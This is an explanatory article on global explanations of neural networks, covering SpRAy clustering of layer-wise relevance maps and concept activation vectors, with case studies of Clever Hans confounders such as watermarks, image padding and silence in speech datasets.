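# Global explanations of neural networks with SpRAy and concept activation vectors, and how to evaluate the clusters they find

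## What a global explanation adds to explanations of single predictions

A neural network that classifies images, recordings or loan applications returns a score for each class, but the score does not show which features of the input produced it. Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain these scores, and its methods work at two levels. A local explanation explains why the model gave a particular output for one input, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves over a class, a dataset or all inputs. Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*, make nearly the same distinction, between explaining a single prediction and explaining several predictions or the entire model.

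People usually want a global explanation to learn a model's strategies, the patterns of evidence it uses repeatedly to reach the same output. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups local explanations of many inputs to look for these strategies. A concept activation vector (CAV) instead represents a property that a person has already named, such as stripes or a watermark, and lets them measure how the model's output responds to it.

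### Why one list of important features is not enough

The distinction between local and global explanations hardly matters for a linear model. The model multiplies each feature by a weight that is the same for every case, then adds up the results. The list of weights is therefore a complete description of the model, and multiplying each weight by the feature's value in a single case gives that feature's contribution to the prediction.

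Nonlinear models have no single ranking of features that holds for every prediction. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which introduced SpRAy, illustrates this with two classifiers that separate one species of iris from two others. The linear classifier relies on sepal width for every flower, while the nonlinear one relies on different combinations of sepal width and length depending on the flower. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) similarly describes a loan applicant whose income is enough to explain the model's decision, although income has low relevance globally because outcomes for other applicants depend on how features interact.

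Averaging the local explanations of many predictions discards information about which features mattered together in the same case. For images, a local explanation is usually a relevance map, which rates each pixel by how much it contributed to the prediction. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked at such maps for a network that recognises ships. In some images the wheelhouse carried most of the relevance, and in others the sails or the bow did. The average of the maps highlighted the centre of the image, which doesn't show how the network recognises ships. Averaging can also cancel evidence. For example, a feature that adds 3 to the score in half the images and subtracts 3 in the other half has an average relevance of zero.

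Averaging within groups of samples works better than averaging over the whole dataset, if the groups are good. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) explained a model that predicts the strength of concrete from its age and ingredients. They split the samples into three clusters and added up the relevance of age and of composition within each. Most of these totals were negative, especially for age, but in one cluster composition contributed positively to the predicted strength. A single total over the dataset would have hidden this. They grouped the samples before explaining the predictions, whereas SpRAy groups samples by their explanations.

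Global explanations do not replace local ones. Activation maximisation, a common global technique, searches for the input that gives a class its highest possible score, such as an ideal ship for the class "ship". Samek and colleagues point out that such a prototype does little to explain a particular example near the decision boundary, where the question is which features counted for and against the class. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, concede that global explanations are usually less accurate than local ones on individual samples. They also doubt whether anyone can combine many local explanations without contradictions. Plumb and colleagues describe a specific form of this problem. If one explanation describes how group A differs from group B, and another how B differs from C, the two together should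 give the difference between A and C, but the way local explanations are produced does not guarantee this.

### Layers, logits and gradients

A deep network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, often the rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero. The vector that a layer computes for an input is called the layer's activation, or the input's representation at that layer. Early layers of an image network tend to respond to edges and corners, and later ones to parts of objects.

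The last layer produces one number per class, called the logit. Most classifiers then use the softmax function to turn the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Methods that trace a prediction back to the input generally start from the logit, as *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) describes for the method explained below. A probability is an awkward starting point because the probability of "ship" can rise just because the evidence for "aeroplane" fell.

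The simplest way to connect the logit to the pixels is the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the logit would change if the pixel's value changed slightly. Gradients take little compute, and concept activation vectors depend on them too, but they have two weaknesses as explanations of a prediction. First, as Lapuschkin and colleagues note, a gradient describes how the output would vary around the input, not what made the output as high as it is. Second, gradients can be noisy. When Samek and colleagues fed the image network VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score itself did. Any heatmap built directly on that gradient would be noisy too.

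### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the original SpRAy, distributes the logit itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined it by a conservation rule. The relevance scores in every layer must add up to the same total, and that total is the output:

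$$f(x) = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p$$

Here $f(x)$ is the logit, $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, and the last sum runs over the pixels. A positive score indicates evidence for the class, and a negative score indicates evidence against it.

Conservation fixes the total. A redistribution rule settles who gets what. In the basic version, each neuron hands its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

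$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k$$

The contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $k$ is its activation $a_i$ times the connecting weight $w_{ik}$. If a neuron feeds several others, its total is the sum of the shares it receives from them. The procedure starts at the logit and repeats layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

In this example, a neuron has three inputs, A, B and C, and has already received a relevance of 10 from the layers above. The table gives each input's activation, weight, and share of that relevance under three rules, starting with the basic rule.

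| Input | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Basic rule | Positive contributions only | Absolute size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| C | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Total | | | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Under the basic rule, A receives four fifths of the relevance, or 8, because it contributed 4 of the total of 5. C receives −2 because it lowered the total. The gradient for each input is its weight, so A and B would get equal scores even though A contributed twice as much as B.

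All three rules conserve relevance, but they assign different relevance to C. The version that counts only positive contributions is in regular use and tends to give cleaner heatmaps, but it hides evidence against the class. The last column adapts a counterexample that Bach and colleagues used to show that conservation alone doesn't guarantee a unique or meaningful answer. It distributes relevance by the absolute size of each contribution, so C appears to support the result even though it was evidence against it.

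Conservation is also less exact in practice than the equation suggests, because most neurons add a constant, the bias, to their weighted sum. If the neuron above had a bias of 5, its sum would be 10, the three inputs would receive 4, 2 and −1, and the other half of the relevance would stay with the bias. Samek and colleagues claim exact conservation only for networks without bias terms. Other rules address further practical problems, for example by adding a small number to the denominator so that the shares do not become very large when the contributions nearly cancel.

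Clusters of relevance maps depend on the rule used to compute the maps as well as on the model's behaviour. Samek and colleagues found that the rule made a large difference for a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Applying one rule to all layers produced maps with so many sign changes that the researchers could learn little from them. With a mixture of rules for different layers, they could pick out baldness, chins and mouths. People need maps they can read, but being easier to read does not make a map more faithful to the model.

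LRP suits global work because it is fast. On VGG-16, Samek and colleagues measured 204 maps a second with LRP, 5.8 with integrated gradients and 2.4 with occlusion. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, while occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records the drop in the score. At these speeds, explaining 100,000 images takes about eight minutes with LRP and more than eleven hours with occlusion.

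### The Clever Hans effect

Clever Hans was a horse, famous at the start of the twentieth century, that appeared to do arithmetic. Investigators found that it was picking up cues from its trainer's face. In machine learning, a Clever Hans strategy scores well on the data at hand by using a feature, called the confounder, that merely correlates with the right answer. The standard example is an image classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's copyright watermark.

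Test accuracy can reveal some bad strategies, such as memorising the training images, but not reliance on a confounder that the test data share. Researchers normally split one dataset at random into training and test data, so a watermark that distinguishes horse images in the training data also distinguishes them in the test data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, add that the validation data, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, usually have the same flaw. The selection then favours the version that exploits the confounder best. The problem appears when the model is used on data in which the correlation has changed or disappeared.

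A confounder can raise a model's score. In an experiment reported in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers used recordings of emotional speech and added the sound of a cough to every utterance labeled "happy" and to no others. They then trained a model on these recordings. The AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so someone comparing only the scores would have chosen the model that relied on the cough.

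Real datasets can contain cues like the cough without anyone planting them. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, trained classifiers on only the silent stretches of widely used clinical speech collections. A classifier that can diagnose a speech disorder from silence must be using something other than speech. In TORGO, a collection for dysarthria (a disorder of the muscles used in speaking), classifiers trained on silence scored higher than those trained on full recordings with all three sets of audio features, in one case 0.90 against 0.87. In a collection of interviews for detecting depression, silence matched or narrowly beat the full recordings with two of the three feature sets. The two Parkinson's collections look better, since silence never beat the full recordings in the unprocessed audio, though in one collection it twice came within 0.01. The exact figures deserve little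 weight, because TORGO has only fifteen speakers and a fifth of them makes a test group of three. Still, the strong results from silence are hard to explain away, and the benchmark scores alone did not reveal the problem.

A network can also become more accurate after a repair and still rely on a misleading feature. Samek and colleagues' age classifier put 56.5% of faces in the correct one of eight age groups, and its relevance maps showed that a broad smile counted against being over 60. Few older people in the training photographs were smiling broadly. After the researchers added a round of training on a large collection of celebrity portraits, accuracy rose to 63.0% and the smile no longer counted against being over 60, but the network had apparently learned to associate glasses with older men.

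Heatmaps exposed the problem here, but looking at a few of them is not a reliable way to find a confounder. Delzer and Bender explain that not every input contains the confounder, so the explanations of many inputs look sound even when the model relies on it elsewhere. If a fifth of a class contains it, ten maps drawn at random will miss it about one time in ten, and if one image in a hundred contains it, ten maps will miss it about nine times in ten. Drawing more maps helps only if someone has the patience to study them and would recognise the confounder on sight. Some strategies also leave no clear mark on a map. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) gives sensitivity to geometric transformations as a case that relevance maps can miss. Such maps show where the evidence is, but they are poor at showing that its size or angle mattered.

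### Discovering a strategy or testing one

Global methods differ in what they examine. Activation maximisation constructs an ideal input for a class or a neuron. Network Dissection, which *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) classes as a global method, checks how well the network's individual units match concepts that people can name. A global surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the network's outputs. Tan and colleagues, for example, train one that gives each feature its own curve, showing how the prediction changes over the feature's whole range. Concept vectors measure the network's response to a named property, and clustering sorts many local explanations into candidate strategies.

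Someone auditing a model must first choose between clustering explanations and testing a concept, depending on whether they already suspect what the model relies on. For example, a hospital that knows its scans come from two machines can test whether its classifier responds to the machine. It can collect scans from each machine, fit a concept activation vector and test it. This takes less work than clustering when the hypothesis is good. An auditor who has no suspicion has no hypothesis to test, so clustering comes first.

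Fraunhofer HHI's *Spectral Relevance Analysis*, a page by the Berlin institute where several of SpRAy's authors work, states the limit of the first route: global methods can measure only features or effects that somebody determined or expected beforehand. The institute is promoting its own alternative, but the point holds for concept vectors. An auditor who tests for effects of the scanner, the patient's age and the ward, and finds none, still doesn't know whether the model relies on a ruler that happens to lie next to the malignant lesions.

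Clustering has different limitations. It can miss a strategy that appears in too few inputs, and Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy performed poorly when the confounder was visually complex or the groups were very unequal in size. This is a problem because the rare group is often the one that matters. Clustering may also miss a strategy that appears equally in every input of a class, because the algorithm then has no contrast from which to form a separate group. It inherits any failures of the underlying explanations, such as the geometric sensitivities above. The clusters are unlabelled, so a person who knows the data has to work out whether a group of heatmaps with bright lower corners reflects a watermark, a patch of grass or an accident of the clustering.

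An auditor can use SpRAy and concept activation vectors in sequence. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to sort images by whether the model seemed to rely on the confounder, then computed a concept activation vector from the resulting labels. Any mistake in the clusters passes into the vector, so the quality of the clusters limits what the vector can show.

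## Grouping relevance maps with SpRAy

SpRAy assumes that a model using the same evidence in two images will produce similar relevance maps. If so, an analyst can group all the maps of a class by similarity and examine a few from each group, which takes far less time than studying hundreds of maps one by one. Lapuschkin and colleagues demonstrated the method on two image classifiers that recognised horses about equally well, although one relied heavily on a watermark.

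### The procedure

The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose a class and compute a relevance map for every image in it.
2. Shrink the maps to one common size.
3. Build a graph in which each map is a node, with edges between maps that closely resemble each other.
4. Compute the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that encodes these connections.
5. Sort the eigenvalues of the Laplacian from smallest to largest and look for a large jump, the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of clusters.
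6. Use the corresponding eigenvectors to assign each map to a cluster.
7. Look at the maps and images in each cluster and work out what they share.

One of the two classifiers in the study accepts images of any shape, so its relevance maps come in different sizes. To make the maps comparable, Lapuschkin and colleagues laid a 20 × 20 grid over each one and added up the relevance in each cell, a step known as sum pooling. This reduces every map to 400 numbers, which speeds up the clustering and, in their experience, makes it more robust. Summing preserves the map's total relevance, so a small but intense patch such as a watermark still counts in full. The exact grid size seems to matter little, since grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave the same qualitative results.

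SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it groups them by where the evidence lies. Two maps that both highlight a horse's head look dissimilar if one head is on the left and the other on the right. Critical Data's toolkit documentation, *SpRAy (Heatmap Clustering)*, advises against the method when maps are extremely noisy or poorly aligned across samples. It also advises against using very few samples, because spectral clustering then becomes unstable.

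A map's total relevance can also affect the comparison. LRP conserves the logit, so the map for an image with a logit of 8 has four times the total relevance of the map for an image with a logit of 2, even if their patterns are the same. Rescaling the maps to the same total would remove this difference, and Lapuschkin and colleagues list normalisation as a possible preprocessing step.

The next choice is how many neighbours to give each map. In the original study, two maps share an edge of weight 1 if either is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the other, and have no edge otherwise. Lapuschkin and colleagues set $k = \log n$, where $n$ is the number of maps, so each map in a class of 300 images has about six neighbours. Weighting the edges by distance instead gave very similar results.

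They took these settings from the standard introduction to the subject, von Luxburg's *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007). She recommends nearest-neighbour graphs as the first choice because they are simple, give a matrix of mostly zeros, and suffer less than other graphs from a badly chosen parameter. She supports $\log n$ less strongly, offering it only as a first approximation for very large graphs, based on theorems about how many neighbours keep a graph connected as the number of points goes to infinity. For smaller graphs, she suggests trying values until the graph is connected or nearly so. A typical class in Lapuschkin and colleagues' study had a few hundred images, so its graph was not very large. Von Luxburg also warns that the clusters can be quite sensitive to the graph and its parameters, so it makes sense to run SpRAy with several values of $k$ and distrust any cluster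 that appears with only one of them.

### Why small eigenvalues indicate groups

Let $W$ be the matrix of edge weights, with $w_{ij} = 1$ if maps $i$ and $j$ are connected and 0 otherwise. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that lists how many connections each map has. The Laplacian is the difference between them:

$$L = D - W$$

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. To see what the eigenvalues of $L$ have to do with clusters, give every map $i$ some number $f_i$. Then

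$$f^\top L f = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} (f_i - f_j)^2$$

The right-hand side adds up the squared differences between the numbers assigned to connected maps, so it is zero only if connected maps have the same number. If the graph consists of two separate pieces, we can assign 1 to every map in one piece and 0 to every map in the other, or the reverse, without creating a difference along any edge. These two assignments are eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0. In general, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces.

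In an example with six maps, A, B and C highlight the lower left corner of the image, while D, E and F highlight the centre. Each map is connected to the other two in its group, so the graph consists of two separate triangles. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The jump from 0 to 3 after the second eigenvalue correctly suggests two clusters.

Real maps rarely separate this cleanly. Suppose that C has some relevance in the centre as well, enough to connect it to D. The Laplacian is now

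$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 & 3 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 3 & -1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one of them is exactly 0, because the graph is now in one piece. The second is still small, though, and the jump from 0.44 to 3 still suggests two clusters. The eigenvector that belongs to 0.44 shows which map goes where. If we scale it so that A gets 1, the values for A to F are 1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1 and −1. The sign separates the two trios, and C and D are closest to zero because they are connected to each other.

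The eigengap moves when more edges connect the triangles. The table shows the effect of adding an edge from B to E and then one from A to F.

| Edges between the triangles | Eigenvalues | Jump after the first | Jump after the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 | 0.44 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0, 2, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 2 | 1 |

With three edges, every map is connected to a map in the other trio. The jump after the first eigenvalue is now larger than the jump after the second, so someone reading the spectrum would conclude there is only one cluster.

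Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate the same effect with synthetic data, recreating an example from von Luxburg. They drew points from four normal distributions centred on 2, 4, 6 and 8 and varied the standard deviation $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.2$ the four groups did not overlap, and the first four eigenvalues were exactly zero, with a distinct gap before the fifth. At $\sigma = 0.4$ some of these four eigenvalues were slightly above zero, but the gap still clearly indicated four groups. At $\sigma = 0.8$, with neighbouring centres two and a half standard deviations apart, no distinct gap remained. Von Luxburg notes that in her version even a person looking at the histogram could not easily tell how many clusters there should be.

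A missing eigengap is weak evidence that a model has a single strategy, because the model may combine two kinds of features in varying proportions, so that the relevance maps form a continuum with no clear boundary.

### From eigenvalues to clusters

For real images, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised Laplacian, which adjusts each entry for the number of connections that the two maps have:

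$$L_{\text{sym}} = D^{-1/2} L D^{-1/2}$$

They normalised the Laplacian so that they could compare eigenvalues on a common scale across classes with different numbers of images. Von Luxburg adds the statistical argument that clustering with the unnormalised Laplacian can produce useless clusters of a single point.

But she prefers another normalised version, $L_{\text{rw}} = D^{-1} L$, because the eigenvectors of $L_{\text{sym}}$ also reflect how many connections each map has, which can distort the clusters. Delzer and Bender use $L_{\text{rw}}$ in their description of SpRAy. The two versions have identical eigenvalues, so an auditor can use either to find the eigengap. The choice can still change which cluster a borderline map joins.

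If the eigengap suggests $m$ clusters, the assignment step uses the eigenvectors of the $m$ smallest eigenvalues. Each map gets one coordinate from each eigenvector, so $m$ numbers replace the original 400. A standard algorithm such as k-means, which assigns every point to the nearest of $m$ centres, then groups the maps by their new coordinates.

Delzer and Bender observe that Lapuschkin and colleagues never explain why they chose spectral clustering, and suggest that one reason may be that it can find clusters of irregular shape. Relevance maps are likely to form such clusters. If a model relies on the rider, and the rider's position varies gradually from the left of the image to the right, the maps form a long chain in which neighbours are similar but the two ends are not. Running k-means directly on the 400 numbers would be simpler, but it tends to cut such a chain into pieces, while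 spectral clustering can keep it together by following the links between neighbours.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also plotted the maps with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a plane. They used it only for display, with a perplexity of 7 (roughly, the number of neighbours considered for each point), and report that small changes to its settings make little difference. The plots help people browse the clusters but do not confirm them. The distances given to t-SNE came from the same neighbour graph as the clusters, so the plots would tend to match the clusters even if the graph were misleading.

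### Two classifiers that recognise horses

PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark for years, contains 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two models on it, and Lapuschkin and colleagues then examined those models with SpRAy.

The Fisher vector classifier, which is not a neural network, measures edges and textures in many small patches of the image and summarises how these measurements are distributed. It computes one summary for the whole image, three for strips and four for quadrants, which preserves some information about where things are, and passes these summaries to a linear classifier. The other model is a deep network that was first trained to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much larger collection, and that the researchers then trained further on PASCAL photographs.

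The table gives each model's average precision in per cent. This measure is high if the model ranks the photographs that contain an object above those that don't.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08 | 88.08 |
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99 | 72.12 |

The network performs much better than the Fisher vector classifier overall, but the two do about equally well on horses. The network's relevance maps highlight the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's often highlight the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs have a copyright watermark. The researchers already knew this from looking at individual maps, so they could use the horse class to test SpRAy against a known answer.

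SpRAy recovered the watermark. The eigenvalues of the Fisher vector maps had clear gaps after the third and the fourth, and the researchers identified four strategies:

- a horse with its rider
- the watermark in portrait photographs
- wooden hurdles and other features of show jumping
- the watermark in landscape photographs

The watermark appears twice in this list. SpRAy separates maps by position, and the watermark's position in the image probably depends on whether the photograph is portrait or landscape. An auditor should therefore expect to merge some clusters rather than count each one as a separate strategy.

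The largest eigenvalue gap for the network's maps came after the first eigenvalue, which suggests a single group. Some of the difference between the two models may come from LRP, because the researchers used different propagation rules for each. The rule for the Fisher vector classifier spreads relevance evenly over each patch, which produces coarser maps.

The watermark was also easy to find because it appeared in nearly the same place in a sizeable share of the class's images. Delzer and Bender illustrate SpRAy with an even easier case, a set of handwritten zeros, half of them red and half white. The relevance maps form two distinct clusters, one for zeros the model recognises by colour and one for zeros it recognises by shape.

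### Removing and inserting the watermark

Similar maps do not prove that the shared feature matters to the output, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the photographs. When they removed the watermark from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The relevance in that corner disappeared and the rest of the map stayed the same. The neural network's output barely changed. When they added the watermark to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse, though it had correctly found none in the original picture.

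These edits do not depend on LRP, so they are better evidence of a difference between the two models than the clusters are. They show that the watermark can determine whether a horse is detected in a particular photograph, and a comparison over the test set suggests that it often does. The Fisher vector classifier detected a considerably larger share of the horses in photographs with the watermark than in those without it, while the network's detection rate was largely the same in both groups. If the watermarked photographs were simply easier, perhaps because they come from a professional source, the network should have done better on them too.

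For the hurdles, the same comparison was misleading. Both models detected more horses in photographs with hurdles, which suggests that both rely on them. But the network's maps highlight the horses and the riders' knees, with hardly any relevance on the hurdles. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the network's success to pose. Photographers at show-jumping events often catch the horse from the front in mid-jump, which gives it a tall, narrow outline. The network detected every horse in the group with the tallest and narrowest outlines. Their explanation is plausible, but it depends on the relevance maps being accurate. Editing the hurdles out of the photographs, as they did with the watermark, would be a more direct test.

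### Choosing which classes to inspect

An auditor with 20 or 1,000 classes also needs to know which ones to inspect first. Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked the PASCAL classes by the second eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian. A value close to zero means the maps almost fall into separate groups, as in the example with two triangles and one edge. For most classes, the second eigenvalue was well above zero and the later eigenvalues rose evenly, which suggests a single group.

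For the Fisher vector classifier, "horse" had the lowest second eigenvalue, followed by "boat" and then, after a noticeable gap, "car". The boat maps formed one main group with one or two smaller ones loosely attached. They showed that the classifier recognises boats by the water around and below them. The boats themselves often counted as evidence against the class because they covered the water. The classifier labelled a photograph of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

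SpRAy was hardly necessary to discover this, because the average of the relevance maps already showed it. The classifier used the water in almost all boat photographs, and water is usually at the bottom of the picture.

### The aeroplane strategy that manual inspection missed

The deep network's average precision for aeroplanes was 88.08, its second highest for any class, and the researchers had looked at heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing a problem. But "aeroplane" had the third-lowest second eigenvalue among the network's classes, with unusually large gaps between several of the smallest eigenvalues. One small cluster contained maps with strong relevance along the top and bottom edges of the image.

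These edges came from the way the researchers had prepared the photographs. The network accepts only square images, so they scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the rest of the square by repeating the border pixels. They then cut out the central 227 × 227 pixels. The repeated pixels form a smooth blue band when the photograph shows an aeroplane in flight, but usually form streaks of different colours when it shows a street or a living room. The network had apparently learned to associate smooth bands with aeroplanes.

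To test this, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the photographs square in five other ways:

- reflecting the image at its border
- cropping it instead of padding it
- filling the area with sky blue
- filling it with a random uniform colour
- filling it with random noise

They then measured how much the network's score for "aeroplane" changed on average, compared with repeating the border pixels.

On photographs of aeroplanes, all five alternatives lowered the average score, noise most of all. A random uniform colour lowered it less than noise did, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour. In two of the photographs that the researchers show, sky blue even raised the score slightly. This order would be expected if the network relies on smooth, sky-coloured borders. The drop with noise is weak evidence on its own, because the network had never seen noisy borders in training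 and they might disturb its predictions for any class.

The photographs without aeroplanes provide better evidence, because padding them with a fitting uniform colour raised the aeroplane score. Reflection, cropping and noise lowered the score here too.

The position of the band also mattered. Uniform padding raised the score more in the about 3,800 landscape photographs, which needed padding at the top and bottom, than in the about 900 portrait photographs, which needed it at the sides. This fits the relevance maps, in which the top and bottom borders were the most prominent. But landscape and portrait photographs probably also differ in content, so this comparison is less conclusive than changing the padding of the same photograph.

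Lapuschkin and colleagues had measured how much relevance falls inside and outside the outlines of the labelled objects. For aeroplanes, relatively little fell outside, so the network did not depend mainly on the borders. They conclude that it detects aeroplanes in part by uniform areas at the top and bottom of the image, and warn that it would often raise false alarms if used with a camera pointing at the sky. This warning is a prediction, unlike the changes in score, which were measured.

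When classifying aeroplanes, the Fisher vector classifier responded to plain background in the upper half of the image, especially the top left, and anything that interrupted this background counted as evidence against an aeroplane. The researchers noticed this strategy when they looked closely at the t-SNE plot. It was less apparent in the eigenvalues, so an auditor who inspects only the classes with a clear eigengap could miss strategies like this one.

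### Why SpRAy groups maps instead of images

Clustering the photographs themselves would group them by what they look like, whether or not the model uses it, though it would avoid having to compute relevance maps. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the horse photographs this way, the eigenvalues suggested a single group, and the arrangement within it followed the composition and colours of the scene. The watermark covers so few pixels that it barely affects the similarity of two photographs, but those pixels have high relevance in the maps of a model that depends on it.

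Clustering the photographs themselves would also give the same clusters for every model. The Fisher vector classifier and the network received the same horse photographs, so only their relevance maps could show that the first relied on the watermark and the second did not.

Clustering the aeroplane photographs themselves puts aircraft against blue sky in one group and aircraft on the ground in another. Clustering the network's relevance maps also separates some of the blue-sky photographs, but because of the relevance at their borders. The photographs alone would have given no reason to suspect that the network was using the padding.

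Lapuschkin and colleagues found a similar contrast in two Atari games. They recorded about 95 seconds of play by networks trained on Breakout and Video Pinball, then clustered both the video frames and the relevance maps for the networks' chosen actions. The frames formed many small clusters, mostly of moments close together in time, while the maps formed fewer, larger clusters that corresponded to phases of the game. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the largest cluster covered the early phase, when the wall was mostly intact. A separate cluster covered the end, after the network had dug a tunnel through the wall and sent the ball above it.

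### What a person still has to decide

Lapuschkin and colleagues describe SpRAy both as semi-automated and as summarising a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction". The first description is more accurate, because the eigengap can be ambiguous even in a successful case, and a person usually has to decide how many clusters there are. The horse maps had gaps after both the third and the fourth eigenvalue, so another analyst might have chosen three clusters. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extends SpRAy, notes that the original study read the eigenvalues manually.

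A person also has to name what the members of a cluster share. SpRAy outputs a list of images for each cluster, and "wooden hurdles and other features of show jumping" is the researchers' description of one list. The same photographs contain jumping horses, riders and tall, narrow outlines, any of which could have been the common feature. The relevance maps narrow the options by showing where the evidence is, but the analyst also needs the photographs and some knowledge of how the data was prepared. The researchers could explain the bright edges of the aeroplane maps because they had padded the images themselves, but this would have been harder for an outside auditor who saw only the padded images.

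The last step is to decide whether the strategy is legitimate. Relying on the watermark clearly isn't, but the hurdles are less clear. They might be acceptable evidence in a tool that sorts an archive of show-jumping photographs, but would be useless in one that counts horses in a field. The same question arises in Video Pinball, where the network learned to ignore the flippers and nudge the virtual table so that the ball repeatedly passed over a scoring switch. This earns a very high score in the Atari game, which allows the nudging, but a real pinball machine would soon register a tilt. Whether to correct the network depends on whether it is meant to play the Atari game or a real machine, which the analysis can't determine.

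## Clustering hidden-layer relevance and activations

SpRAy compares relevance maps cell by cell, so it can miss confounders that have no fixed location, such as a plaster that can lie on any side of a mole or a reddish tint that covers the whole photograph. To catch these, an auditor can cluster the network's hidden-layer relevance or activations instead of the input relevance maps.

### Heatmaps, activations or hidden-layer relevance

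A heatmap shows where in an image a network found evidence, but not which feature it used there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network recognising a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap highlighted the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It could not show whether the stripe's colour or shape mattered, because both occupy the same pixels. Heatmaps for other birds also almost always highlighted the head or upper body, so clustering them would probably reveal little about how the network tells species apart.

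Hidden layers separate such features better. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, each layer applies a set of filters at every position in the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel. One channel may respond to red patches and another to dark, round eyes. Adding up each channel's grid reduces an image to one number per channel, for example 512 numbers for 512 channels, and these numbers change little when the object moves. But they no longer show where anything is, so a strategy that depends on position, such as relying on the smooth bands at the top and bottom of the aeroplane photographs, could be harder to find.

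The list can contain activations or relevance scores. An activation shows how strongly the network detected something, but not whether the network used it. If the logit were a weighted sum of the channels, a channel with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0 would contribute nothing, so its relevance would be 0. LRP already computes the relevance of every hidden neuron as it works back to the pixels, so obtaining these scores takes no extra computation.

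Achtibat and colleagues clustered the channels of one VGG-16 layer by activation, and four channels that respond to buttons and keys ended up in the same group. All four were active on a picture of a remote control. But for the class "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance, the channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance, and the fourth had none. For "laptop", the signs were almost reversed. The channels looked redundant when compared by activation, but the network uses them to tell the two classes apart.

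Activations can also fail to reveal a confounder. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, researchers added a grey patch of 3 × 3 pixels to images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In one copy of the data, they made the patch an ordinary confounder by adding it to a quarter of the aeroplanes. In another, they planted a backdoor, as an attacker would, by adding the patch to a tenth of all images and relabelling those images "aeroplane". They trained a network on each copy and looked for outliers among the activations of the "aeroplane" images, along the direction in which these activations varied most. This identified the backdoor images perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0, but the AUC for the ordinary confounder was barely above 0.5.

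This is probably because a frog with a patch shares only the patch with aeroplanes, while an aeroplane with a patch also has all the other features of its class. The result is a reason for caution about activations, but it doesn't prove that they can't reveal confounders, since clustering is more flexible than a search along one direction. Both networks were also weak, with validation accuracy below 50%.

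### Ranking classes with extended SpRAy

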